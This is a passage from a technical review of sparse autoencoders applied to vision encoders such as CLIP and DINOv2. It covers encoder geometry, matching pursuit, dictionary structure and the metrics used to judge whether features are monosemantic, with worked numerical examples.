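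SAEs that cap L0 directly use far fewer features. The TopK SAEs that Joseph and colleagues trained on the residual stream explained 68% to 83% of the variance with 64 features per token. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a dictionary for a different encoder, DINOv2, that has 32,000 atoms, uses 8 per token and explains more than 88% of the variance. The 8 and the 700 aren't directly comparable because the encoders and dictionaries differ, and the remaining variance may well need hundreds of features. Still, a few features can describe most of what varies between patch tokens. A fair comparison with text would count features at the same dictionary width and share of variance explained, which the comparison with GPT-2 doesn't do.

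The differences within CLIP are more trustworthy because the centre patches, edge patches and CLS token all went through the same SAE. The remaining confound is the size of the activations. If an activation doubles, the squared error from leaving out a component quadruples, while the L1 penalty for including it only doubles. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and atoms at right angles, the SAE drops any component smaller than 0.05, so it would drop a component of 0.04 but keep the same component in an activation twice as large. Joseph and colleagues observe that the CLS token in layer 0 has a small norm and that some patch tokens have very large ones, so the CLS token's early sparsity may partly reflect its small norm.

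The centre effect also appears without an L1 penalty. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs for a larger CLIP encoder, each with exactly 32 active features per token. Throughout training, edge patches were easier to reconstruct than central ones, presumably because the main subject of a photograph is usually in the middle. The post describes this finding as preliminary, and central patches would also have higher squared error if their activation vectors were longer.

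### Training on patches or on whole images

In a language model, researchers normally train an SAE on every token. With an image encoder, they can instead use one vector per image, either the CLS token or the encoder's final output. This takes much less compute, since the DINOv2 model that Fel and colleagues studied produces 261 tokens per image. It also suits questions about whole images, such as whether a feature matches an ImageNet class. However, one code then has to describe everything in the image. If *k* is 32, a street scene gets 32 features for its cars, people, shop signs, weather and photographic style together. A small object can be missing from the code because the summary vector does not represent it or because its features are not among the 32 most active. The code also does not show where in the image a feature occurs.

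Training on patch tokens can find features that exist only locally. Fel and colleagues found that the 50 DINOv2 features that matter most for segmentation, the task of outlining objects, all fired in narrow bands along contours. A summary vector might encode that an image contains a tower, but it is less likely to encode where the tower's edge runs.

However, a feature can fire on one patch and represent something in another, because attention moves information between tokens. Fel and colleagues found that for several ImageNet classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important features fired all over the image except on the animal. When they masked the animal, the feature stopped firing. They call these "Elsewhere" features. Someone looking at a heatmap of one might wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the background.

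Other properties may be missing from the patch tokens altogether. This version of DINOv2 has four registers, which are extra tokens used for global processing. Like the CLS token, they don't correspond to any patch. Fel and colleagues trained their SAE on all the tokens and found hundreds of features that fired only on registers, for properties such as lighting, motion blur, lens distortion and artistic style. An SAE trained on patches alone would have missed them. Only one feature fired exclusively on the CLS token, and it fired on every image, so the CLS token's informative features must also fire on other tokens. The CLS token is also just one token in 261, so setting aside atoms for it would do little to reduce the training loss.

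### The geometry each encoder assumes

An SAE's encoder has a built-in assumption about how concepts are arranged in activation space. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives this assumption from each feature's receptive field, the set of activations on which the feature is active. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature fires when a weighted sum of the activation's numbers exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. It can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. Suppose three concepts form clusters of equal size at 1, 2 and 3 on a line. Any feature that fires at 2 also fires at 1 or at 3, so at best half of its firings belong to the middle concept.

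TopK features compete with one another for the *k* places. Doubling an activation doesn't change their ranking, apart from the effect of the biases, so TopK separates concepts by direction and largely ignores size. It also spends the same number of features on every token, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions. (BatchTopK, which fixes only the average, relaxes this second assumption.)

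Hindupur and colleagues tested both predictions on artificial clusters. They scored features with F1, which combines the share of a feature's firings that fall on the concept with the share of the concept it covers. ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, and no more than 0.5 on one that it couldn't. In a second experiment, five clusters spanned 6 to 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* was larger than the cluster's dimension, whereas ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more features on higher-dimensional clusters.

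The same paper introduces SpaDE, an SAE whose encoder measures the activation's distance from learned reference points. On DINOv2 tokens from ten ImageNet classes, SpaDE's best features matched the classes better than the other SAEs' did, and matched four of them perfectly, including gas pumps and French horns. This is an easy test, with ten very different classes and only 200 features. SpaDE makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts. Hindupur and colleagues offer SpaDE as an illustration, not as the best SAE for every purpose.

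### Curved concepts

A concept with more than one dimension can be reconstructed well and still be hard to recognise in the features. For example, an encoder might represent hue as a circle in a plane. Four atoms pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct every hue exactly, with at most two active at a time. Each fires on half of all hues, so none has an obvious name. Twelve atoms spaced 30 degrees apart can approximate any hue with only one active. The nearest atom is never more than 15 degrees off, and the squared error averages about 2% of the squared length. If the dictionary has atoms to spare, sparsity favours the twelve. They would get sensible names such as "orange", but no single atom would show that hues form a circle.

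In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call the solution with a small fixed group of atoms *capture* and the one in which separate atoms cover separate regions *shattering*. *Dilution* lies between the two, with many overlapping features firing at each point and no small group accounting for the whole shape. They built artificial activations from 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, and trained TopK SAEs on them. Capture was best at about four active features and got worse with fewer or more. They then trained five kinds of SAE on the language model Llama 3.1 8B and found dilution, since known curved concepts, including days, colours and years, needed far more features than they have dimensions.

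Their experiments on real activations don't include a vision encoder. But the curve detectors of InceptionV1, each tuned to its own range of orientations, look much like atoms spread around a circle. If they are, the detectors that Gorton's SAE added in the gaps may divide one continuous concept more finely instead of capturing separate concepts that the neurons didn't represent.

### Matching pursuit step by step

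Hierarchies cause trouble even when every concept is a straight direction. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, start from earlier evidence that a general concept tends to be at right angles to its special cases, while the special cases overlap with one another. A small made-up dictionary with this structure is

- dog = (1, 0, 0)
- spaniel = (0, 1, 0)
- terrier = (0, 0.8, 0.6)

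Suppose a picture of a spaniel has the activation 1·dog + 2·spaniel = (1, 2, 0). A simple one-pass encoder scores each atom by its dot product with the activation, which gives 1 for dog, 2 for spaniel and 1.6 for terrier. With *k* = 2, it keeps spaniel and terrier and drops dog. Terrier scores high only because its atom overlaps with the spaniel atom.

Matching pursuit, an older algorithm from sparse coding, chooses one atom at a time:

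1. Set the residual, the part still to be explained, to the whole activation, (1, 2, 0).
2. Take the dot product of the residual with every atom and pick the largest. This is spaniel, with 2.
3. Record 2 as the spaniel coefficient and subtract 2·spaniel, leaving (1, 0, 0).
4. Score all the atoms again on the new residual. Dog now has 1, and spaniel and terrier have 0.
5. Record 1 for dog and subtract it. The residual is zero, and the code is correct.

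Subtracting the spaniel removed the false evidence for a terrier before the second choice.

Training could fix the one-pass encoder in this example, since the row of weights (0, 0, 1.67) gives 1 for terrier and 0 for dog and spaniel. Such rows exist only because the three atoms fit into three dimensions, whereas the three colours in the earlier example lay in a plane.

Matching pursuit also makes mistakes, because it corrects a coefficient only if it picks the same atom again. For example, suppose a picture contains both breeds, with 1·spaniel + 0.5·terrier = (0, 1.4, 0.3). The first step assigns 1.4 to spaniel, which includes part of the terrier's contribution, and the second step assigns only 0.18 to terrier instead of 0.5. The code is misleading after two steps, though further steps shrink the error.

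Costa and colleagues turned the algorithm into an SAE, called MP-SAE, by using a fixed number of its steps as the encoder and training the dictionary along with them. They first tested it on an artificial hierarchy of 20 concepts, 11 at the top level and three children under each of three of those. When siblings overlapped only a little, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs pulled the child features towards their parents. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but gave siblings a negative overlap that the true concepts didn't have. MP-SAE kept the levels apart and also recovered the correct overlap between siblings. It too failed when siblings overlapped strongly, as the example with two breeds would suggest, and it lost the relations between siblings before those between levels.

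Costa and colleagues compared the methods on final-layer activations from real vision encoders, namely SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and a standard vision transformer. MP-SAE explained more variance at comparable sparsity on all four. Its dictionary atoms overlap more than those of other SAEs, but the atoms it activates together overlap less. MP-SAE also lets the user change the number of active features after training. Each extra step can only reduce the error, while a TopK SAE can get worse when it keeps more features than it did in training. On CLIP, MP-SAE also weakened the modality split, in which a dictionary tends to give images and text separate features for the same concept.

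MP-SAE's better reconstruction is only weak evidence for hierarchical concepts. Its step-by-step encoder searches for the code more thoroughly than a one-pass encoder, so it should reconstruct better whether or not the concepts are hierarchical. Only the artificial hierarchy had known concepts to check the features against. MP-SAE is also slower, since every active feature requires another comparison with the whole dictionary.

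### Sparsity penalties for TopK

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) addresses TopK's weaknesses while keeping the one-pass encoder. TopK discards every value below the *k* largest, so the reconstruction loss does not keep those values small. With *k* = 64, a feature could rank 65th on thousands of unrelated images without increasing the loss, and rank in the top 64 on others.

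The first penalty is the sum of the unselected values. The second is the sum of all the values divided by their length as a vector, which is lower when a few values dominate. For the values (1, 1, 1, 1) it is 4/2 = 2, and for (3, 4, 0, 0) it is 7/5 = 1.4. Scaling all the values equally doesn't change this ratio, so the second penalty doesn't cause the overall shrinkage that an L1 penalty does. Both penalties apply only to features that TopK selected at least once in the current batch, because an unselected feature would get pushed down with nothing to pull it back up. In one configuration with CLIP, applying the first penalty to every feature raised the number of features that never fired from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192.

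Jacquier and colleagues trained on whole-image vectors from CLIP, SigLIP 2 and a supervised vision transformer. They scored monosemanticity by how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. For CLIP on ImageNet with *k* = 64, the average score rose from 0.464 to 0.505 with the first penalty and to 0.483 with the second, and reconstruction did not get worse. At *k* = 32, the first penalty raised the score from 0.346 to 0.474 for the supervised transformer, but only from 0.586 to 0.594 for SigLIP 2.

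They chose the strength of each penalty to maximise this same score on validation images, which somewhat favours the new methods. But a separate measure using class labels supports the result. At *k* = 32 on CLIP, the share of a feature's activating images that came from its most common class rose from 22% to 28% with the first penalty. Both penalties also stopped the error from rising when the SAE kept more than *k* features after training, but only the second helped when it kept fewer. It is an open question whether the gains carry over to patch tokens.

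### What the DINOv2 dictionary looks like

The 32,000-atom dictionary of DINOv2 gives the most detailed picture so far of how an image encoder's features are arranged. Fel and colleagues built it with an archetypal SAE, which restricts atoms to mixtures of real activations so that repeated training runs produce more similar dictionaries. To find the features that matter for a task, they multiplied each feature's average coefficient by its weight in a linear model trained for that task.

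Classification drew on features from across the dictionary, while segmentation and depth estimation relied on smaller, more compact groups. The depth features fell mainly into three families, which responded to converging perspective lines, shadows and changes in how fine the texture is. DINOv2 learned these cues from photographs without depth labels.

The angles between atoms are further from 90 degrees than the linear representation hypothesis predicts. Many atoms form tight clusters, and they overlap more than random directions do. Some pairs point in almost exactly opposite directions, such as the atoms for white shirts and black shirts, or for vertical and horizontal lines. Part of this follows from the method, because an SAE's coefficients can't be negative, so it needs two atoms to represent opposite directions along one axis. The clustering may also be partly due to the method, because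 atoms that must be mixtures of real activations can't spread out freely. Fel and colleagues add that activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and that an SAE would naturally put more atoms along those directions.

Three features also fired across the whole dataset instead of sparsely. They indicated whether a token was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. A linear decoder could recover a patch's exact position up to about layer 8, and by the final layers the position information had shrunk to two dimensions. Sparse features seem an odd way to describe position, since they are meant to be absent most of the time, while every patch has a position and position varies continuously.

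As an alternative, Fel and colleagues propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It holds that a token is the sum of a few mixtures, each drawn from its own group of reference points called archetypes. A token might be

(0.7·rabbit + 0.3·hare) + (0.6·left + 0.4·centre)

The weights in each bracket are non-negative and add up to 1. A token's weight on "rabbit" therefore can't exceed 1, whereas the value along a linear direction has no upper limit. Attention produces sums of this form because each head outputs a weighted average of vectors and the layer adds the heads' outputs. The proof doesn't cover the nonlinear MLPs that follow attention, so the structure may not hold after them.

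Fel and colleagues stress that the evidence is preliminary. Straight lines between two tokens quickly leave the region where real tokens lie, while paths through neighbouring tokens stay close to it, but this would be true of many curved shapes. Mixtures of just ten archetypes per image also matched the SAE's reconstruction error, but those archetypes come from the image's own tokens, while the SAE has to use one dictionary for all images. If the hypothesis is right, the features would also be harder to find. Fel and colleagues prove that different sets of mixtures can generally produce the same activations, so a single layer's activations wouldn't be enough to recover the archetypes. They suggest also using the attention weights and earlier layers.

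## Monosemantic features and how to measure them

A feature is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept, and polysemantic if it responds to several. The difference matters for any use of a dictionary. If a feature labeled "parrot" also fires on rulers, the label is misleading, and removing the feature would also affect pictures of rulers. "One concept" has no exact definition, so researchers measure proxies, such as the similarity of the images that activate a feature or how well the feature matches human-assigned labels.

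Monosemanticity is different from sparsity, though the two are easy to confuse. A feature that fires on only one image in a thousand can still respond to both parrots and rulers. Conversely, the position features that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2 fire across the whole dataset, yet each has a single meaning.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee monosemantic features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct number of atoms and the correct L0. When some directions were much more common than others, four types of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common, and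 TopK recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three almost none.

A monosemantic feature can still be given the wrong name. Klotz and colleagues looked for the feature that best matched the label "sports ball" in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. The four images that activated it most strongly all showed tennis, but one had no visible ball. The feature may well be monosemantic, but its concept is probably tennis rather than sports balls.

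### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose a feature fires on tomatoes, red balloons and stop lights. One person might count "red round things" as a single concept, while another sees three unrelated objects. Both readings fit the definition because it doesn't specify which concepts are allowed. A sensible test is whether the description predicts new cases. "Red round things" is a good description if the feature also fires on cherries and red buttons, but not on green apples or bricks. If the feature fires only on the original three objects, the description just summarizes them.

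Klotz and colleagues found a real example of this with "orange upperparts", a label in the bird photograph dataset CUB. The features they matched to it fired most strongly on birds with orange plumage, but in three of the top four images the orange was on the underside. "Orange bird" is arguably a single concept, but it is different from the one in the label.

A concept can also be split across several features, as with the bird's striped belly, even if each feature is monosemantic. A dictionary with only monosemantic features may therefore have no single feature for the concept someone wants to detect or remove.

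The third difficulty arises when a feature's ten strongest images all show parrots but hundreds of weaker ones show all sorts of things. Someone who looks only at the top ten will call it a parrot feature. That may be good enough for detecting parrots, since a threshold can screen out the weak responses, but it's more of a problem for editing, because setting the feature to zero changes every image on which it fires. Anyone designing a score has to decide how much the weak responses should count.

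### The MonoSemanticity score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, score a feature by how similar its images are to one another:

1. Run a large, varied set of images through the model and the SAE, and record the feature's coefficient for each image.
2. Rescale the coefficients so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the rescaled value for image *n* aₙ.
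3. Run the same images through a separate image encoder, DINOv2, and compute the cosine similarity sₙₘ between the vectors of each pair of images.
4. Average the similarities over all pairs, weighting each pair by aₙaₘ.

As a formula, with both sums running over all pairs of different images,

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Suppose a feature fires on three images, with rescaled coefficients of 1 for parrot A, 0.5 for parrot B and 0.2 for a ruler. The similarities below are made up.

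| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot A, parrot B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Parrot A, ruler | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Parrot B, ruler | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.8 | | 0.49 |

The score is 0.49/0.8, or about 0.61. Without the ruler, it would be 0.9.

The weighting makes the score sensitive to unrelated images with small coefficients. For example, suppose ten parrot images each have a coefficient of 1 and a similarity of 0.9 to one another, the unrelated images each have a coefficient of 0.1, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.05. With 20 unrelated images, the score is 0.62. With 1,000, it is 0.06, because the many weak pairs together outweigh the 45 pairs of parrot images.

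To compare the score with human judgment, Pach and colleagues showed people two sets of strongly activating images and asked which set was more focused on one thing. The study had 1,000 questions and 71 participants, with three answers per question and the majority deciding. People agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 57% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. (The 2025 preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* gave an overall figure of 79.0%.)

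The overall figure assumes that score differences are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. Two features picked at random from one dictionary may often have closer scores than this assumes, which would lower agreement. The participants also saw only strongly activating images, so the study supports using image similarity but doesn't test how the score treats weak responses.

### Gains over neurons

Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on CLS tokens and final outputs from a CLIP image encoder. For the encoder's final output, the best single feature in each dictionary scored as follows:

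| Atoms per dimension | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The encoder's best neuron scored 0.01, where a neuron is one coordinate of the activation. For SigLIP and two other encoders, the best SAE features also scored far above the best neurons.

These are maximum scores, and a wider dictionary is more likely to contain one very high-scoring feature. A score of 1.00 requires practically identical images, which could happen if a feature fires only on two near-duplicates. The scores of all the features are more informative. With one atom per dimension, about 90% of the Matryoshka SAE's features scored higher than the original neurons. Overall, scores rose up to four atoms per dimension and then fell. Very wide dictionaries did worse than the narrowest one, although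 the number of high-scoring features kept growing. Allowing fewer active features per image also raised the scores, but it reduced the variance the SAE explained from 75% with 50 active features to 31% with one.

The comparison with neurons is less fair than it looks, because a neuron in this part of a transformer takes both positive and negative values. After rescaling, an unremarkable value near zero can end up around 0.5. Suppose a neuron has a rescaled value of 1 on ten parrots and 0.5 on 1,000 other images. Pairs of parrots then carry less than 0.1% of the weight, and the score is close to the average similarity of all the images. Almost any neuron of this sort would score near zero, even if it responded strongly only to parrots. Pach and colleagues show a neuron that fires strongly on both cellphones and rulers, so at least some neurons are polysemantic in the ordinary sense, but we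 can't tell how many from the score of 0.01.

### Two formulas with the same name

The preprint's formula for the score divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of their weights, so its result depends heavily on how often a feature fires. If the two parrots and the ruler belong to a set of 1,000 images and the feature is inactive on the rest, the published formula still gives 0.61, while the preprint's gives about 0.000001.

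The preprint nevertheless lists scores as high as 1.00. Its formula could produce such scores only if every image in the set fully activated the feature and all the images were nearly identical, so the scores presumably came from the published formula.

Chiaburu and colleagues used the preprint's formula. Their average scores ranged from 0.0004 to 0.106, and they contrast these with roughly 0.1 to 0.6 in the earlier work, pointing out that they trained their SAEs on patches instead of whole images. Whatever effect patch training has, the two sets of scores aren't comparable because of the formula.

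The formula probably also explains why they found that DINOv2's raw coordinates scored higher than SAE features (0.060 to 0.050 in the final layer), the reverse of what Pach and colleagues found. Raw coordinates are rarely near zero after rescaling, so dividing by the number of pairs favors them. Among the SAEs, too, the type with the most active features had the highest average score and the type with the fewest had the lowest, in all nine combinations of encoder and dataset.

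### The choice of encoder for judging similarity

Even with the same formula, the score depends on which encoder measures the similarity between images. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) found that the average similarity between pairs of images was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in the image-text model BLIP-2 and 0.07 in DINOv3. A feature that fired on images at random would therefore score about 0.52 if CLIP measured similarity. As expected, SAEs scored highest when CLIP measured similarity and lowest when DINOv3 did, regardless of which model the SAE was trained on.

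Pach and colleagues used DINOv2 as the judge in their main results, so those scores are on the same scale. Chiaburu and colleagues used a different judge for each of the three encoders they studied, so we can't use their scores to rank the encoders.

Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no outside encoder. For two images on which a feature fires, they divide the number of dictionary features active on both by the number active on either. They count a feature as active only if its coefficient is above its average in the training data. If each image has 30 active features and they share 10, the ratio is 10/50 = 0.2. The feature's score is this ratio averaged over pairs of its images.

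For SAEs trained on DINOv3, this measure ranked features much as the MonoSemanticity score did, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 configurations. It also seemed to do better in one case where the two disagreed. It gave 0.12 to a feature for islands and musical instruments and 0.05 to a more mixed feature for animals, textures, boats and food, whereas the MonoSemanticity score rated the more mixed feature slightly higher.

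However, the new score is high when a feature's images also share other properties. Tomatoes, balloons and stop lights share little apart from being red and round, so a feature for red round things would probably get a low score from either method, even if it fired on every red round thing and nothing else.

### Predicting a feature's response from a description

Another approach is to describe a feature in words and test whether the description predicts when it fires. Researchers have done this with language models for some time, by giving one model the text and the feature's coefficient on each token. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the method to images, where the patches have to be turned into words first:

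1. Train an SAE on patch tokens, and find the ten images with the highest average coefficient for a feature.
2. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have a captioning model describe the texture, shapes and colors in each cell.
3. Give a language model, the explainer, the captions for five of the images together with the feature's strength in each cell, on a scale from 0 to 10. Ask it for the common concept.
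4. Give the same model, now acting as the simulator, this explanation and the captions for the other five images and five random ones. Ask it to predict the feature's strength in each of the 160 cells.
5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. This is the feature's autointerpretability score.

In one example, the explainer described a feature as responding to green vegetation, and the simulator's predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the actual values. For several cells, the simulator predicted 9 when the actual value was 5. Errors like this lower the correlation only a little, because it depends on the pattern of the predictions, not their overall level.

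The captions carry information about the features. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions in one configuration, the average score fell from 0.35 to about zero. But they scored only 200 of the 12,288 features in each dictionary, chosen for their high average coefficients. This selection favors features that fire often and over large areas, so the average scores may not hold for rarer features.

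They also asked people to do the explainer's and simulator's jobs for two features, one for tree branches and one for water. After they removed unusable responses, 16 participants remained. The language model scored 0.66 on branches and 0.88 on water, compared with averages of 0.51 and 0.63 for people. Across 14 images, the model's scores correlated with people's at 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. This is some evidence that the same images are difficult for both people and the model. With only two features, the survey can't show whether ranking features by score would match how people would rank them.

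### Why the metrics disagreed

Chiaburu and colleagues compared the autointerpretability score, the MonoSemanticity score and several other metrics across 27 combinations of SAE type, encoder and dataset. The other metrics included reconstruction, sparsity, the greatest overlap between two atoms, and the distance from atoms to real activations. They expected SAEs that did well on one metric to do well on others. Only three pairs of metrics had a correlation above 0.6 in absolute value, and only one of those had the expected sign, with atoms lying further from real activations in SAEs with more active features. The MonoSemanticity and autointerpretability scores didn't correlate strongly with each other or with any other metric.

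They conclude that no single metric can verify that an SAE is interpretable. That's probably right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. They computed the MonoSemanticity scores with the preprint's formula, so the scores largely reflect how often features fire. Most of the SAEs were also hardly sparse. The "vanilla" SAEs, which use ReLU with an L1 penalty, had about 6,000 features active on a typical patch, half of the total, and the TopK SAEs had 20% active. Only the matching-pursuit SAEs, with about 100 active features, resemble those in other studies. Despite the lack of correlation here, the published MonoSemanticity score might still correlate with the autointerpretability score in properly sparse dictionaries.

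### Matching features to human annotations

Labelled datasets let researchers check features against concepts that people use. Klotz and colleagues used the 312 attributes labelled in CUB, such as bill shape and wing color, and the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO. They treated each feature as on or off for each image and looked for the features that best reproduced each label.

Since a concept may be split across features, the procedure lets up to three features represent it. Suppose a label applies to images 1 to 6 out of ten. Feature A fires on images 1, 2 and 3, and feature B fires on 4, 5 and 7. The procedure first picks A, which has no false positives, and then looks for a feature that covers the remaining images, 4, 5 and 6. It picks B and counts the concept as present if either feature fires, which raises the F1 score from 0.67 for A alone to 0.83. The procedure stops when adding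 another feature no longer improves F1.

Allowing several features per concept gave better matches than allowing one, for all four types of SAE. But the procedure joins features with "or", which suits a concept split into kinds, such as striped sparrows and striped woodpeckers. The paper's own example, a striped belly split into stripes and belly, would need "and", because with "or" a bird with striped wings and a plain belly also counts as a match.

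A feature can also match a concept well because it responds to something that often appears with it, such as a tennis court with a ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as the same bird with a plain breast and with a spotted one. After automatic checks and manual review, they had 2,933 pairs of bird images. They also had 2,534 pairs of COCO scenes in which the generator had removed one kind of object from one of the two images.

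The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, measures whether the matched features respond to the edit. For each attribute, the net change is the share of pairs in which its features switch on minus the share in which they switch off. The TAPAScore is the net change for the added attribute minus the net change for the removed one. For example, if the features for "spotted", the added attribute, switch on in 60% of pairs and off in 5%, while those for "plain", the removed attribute, switch on in 10% and off in 40%, the TAPAScore is (0.60 − 0.05) − (0.10 − 0.40) = 0.85. The maximum is 2 for the bird images but 1 for the COCO scenes, where nothing is added, so scores from the two datasets aren't on the same scale.

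Features matched to attributes that the edit should have left alone also changed in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for COCO scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, though a fifth is a fair amount for edits meant to change only one thing. Some of these changes may come from errors in the edits, since reviewers in a blind recheck rejected about 11% of the bird pairs that the automatic check had passed.

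### The effect of dictionary width

Klotz and colleagues trained dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 atoms on whole-image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2. Wider dictionaries match labels better by chance alone, so they subtracted the matching score of an untrained SAE of the same width from each dictionary's score.

For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP vectors of birds, matching improved up to 2,048 atoms, but the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Features in the wide dictionaries coincided with the labels more often but responded less correctly when the attribute itself changed. On COCO, the TAPAScore of TopK and BatchTopK SAEs also fell in the widest dictionaries, while matching held steady or improved.

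The pattern isn't universal. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on birds, the two scores rose and fell together, and matching peaked at 512 atoms for BatchTopK and 256 for Matryoshka. JumpReLU's TAPAScore on birds changed little with width. With DINOv2, the declines were generally milder, and the Matryoshka SAE had its best TAPAScores on birds in the widest dictionaries.

Overfitting may explain part of the decline on birds. The reconstruction error of BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on unseen birds increased with width, which suggests that the dataset was too small for the wider SAEs. Overfitting can't explain the results on COCO, where reconstruction kept improving. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate widths, but the widths they call moderate are small compared with those in other work. CLIP's vectors have more than 512 dimensions, so the dictionaries with 256 or 512 atoms weren't overcomplete.

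Simple classifiers trained on the labels did much better than any of the SAEs at recovering the attributes from the same CLIP vectors. The vectors therefore contain information about the attributes that the SAEs don't isolate in one or a few features. The SAEs did especially badly on rare attributes. For "purple underparts", none of the four images that most strongly activated the feature had the attribute.

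### Comparisons with random baselines

A metric that gives similar scores to trained and untrained SAEs can't measure what training adds. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random coefficients. Their matching score dropped clearly in both cases, and the TAPAScore fell almost to zero. The MonoSemanticity score, averaged over all features, barely changed. They note that its inventors designed it for single features rather than whole dictionaries, so this result is mainly evidence against using the average to choose between SAEs.

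Korznikov and colleagues ran a harder test on language models, with baselines that are only partly random. In one, the atoms stay fixed at random directions while the encoder learns. In another, the encoder's weights are random and the atoms learn. In the third, the atoms can move, but the cosine similarity between each atom and its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, the results were:

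| Test | Fully trained | Atoms kept near random start | Atoms fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy of one feature at detecting a concept | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Success at editing one fact and leaving others intact | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

They also had a language model describe features and then use the descriptions to predict which texts would activate each feature. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% of the time for the one whose atoms stayed near their starting points. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

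Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. The evidence for this is strongest in concept detection, where fixed random atoms came within 0.03 of the trained SAE, presumably because the test picks the best of 73,728 features for each concept and some will fit by chance. In the editing test, however, the trained SAE was clearly better than the two baselines with fixed parts.

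The best-performing baseline is also the least random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction allows an atom to turn by 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. An SAE with such atoms could have learned a good deal about the model's features, so its good scores don't show that the tests fail to detect learning.

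The evidence on images is thinner. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and fully random SAEs on four layers of CLIP by looking at images that activated each feature at several levels, not only the highest. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 had clearer meanings than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They give no scores for this comparison. The TAPAScore passed a test against an untrained SAE, but that baseline is easier to beat than an SAE whose encoder has learned to use random atoms. Applying the TAPAScore to the partly random baselines would be a better test of both.

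### Classifiers, encoders and diffusion models

The only one of these scores that puts a classifier and other image encoders on the same scale is the autointerpretability score. Chiaburu and colleagues applied it to a standard vision transformer, trained to classify images, as well as to DINOv2 and SigLIP. Averaged over their three datasets, the scores were:

| Type of SAE | Share of features active | Vision transformer | DINOv2 | SigLIP |
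|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 50% | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

With the L1 penalty, SigLIP's features were the easiest to predict from a description and the classifier's were the hardest. With matching pursuit, the only sparse SAE of the three, the classifier's features were much easier to predict than SigLIP's and almost as easy as DINOv2's. The type of SAE made more difference than the type of model, so this evidence doesn't justify calling one model's features more monosemantic than another's.

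The annotation tests lead to a similar conclusion about CLIP and DINOv2. On birds, Klotz and colleagues got slightly better peak matches from DINOv2 with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, but better ones from CLIP with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs.

The evidence for convolutional classifiers can't be converted into any of the scores above. Network Dissection scored individual neurons by how well they outlined labelled regions. Gorton closely examined curve detectors and Sharma closely examined aircraft features, but neither study estimated what share of its dictionary was monosemantic.

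None of these studies scored a diffusion model, and the scores would have to be adapted first. The MonoSemanticity score assumes one coefficient per image, but a diffusion model's features have a coefficient for each position and denoising step. One could take the average or maximum over steps and compare the finished images. But a feature that fires early may affect the layout, which an encoder trained to recognise objects could easily fail to capture. The matching score needs labelled images, and a generated image has no labels until a person or another model adds them. The prompt is a poor substitute because the image may lack something in the prompt or contain something that isn't in it.

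## Whether training twice gives the same dictionary

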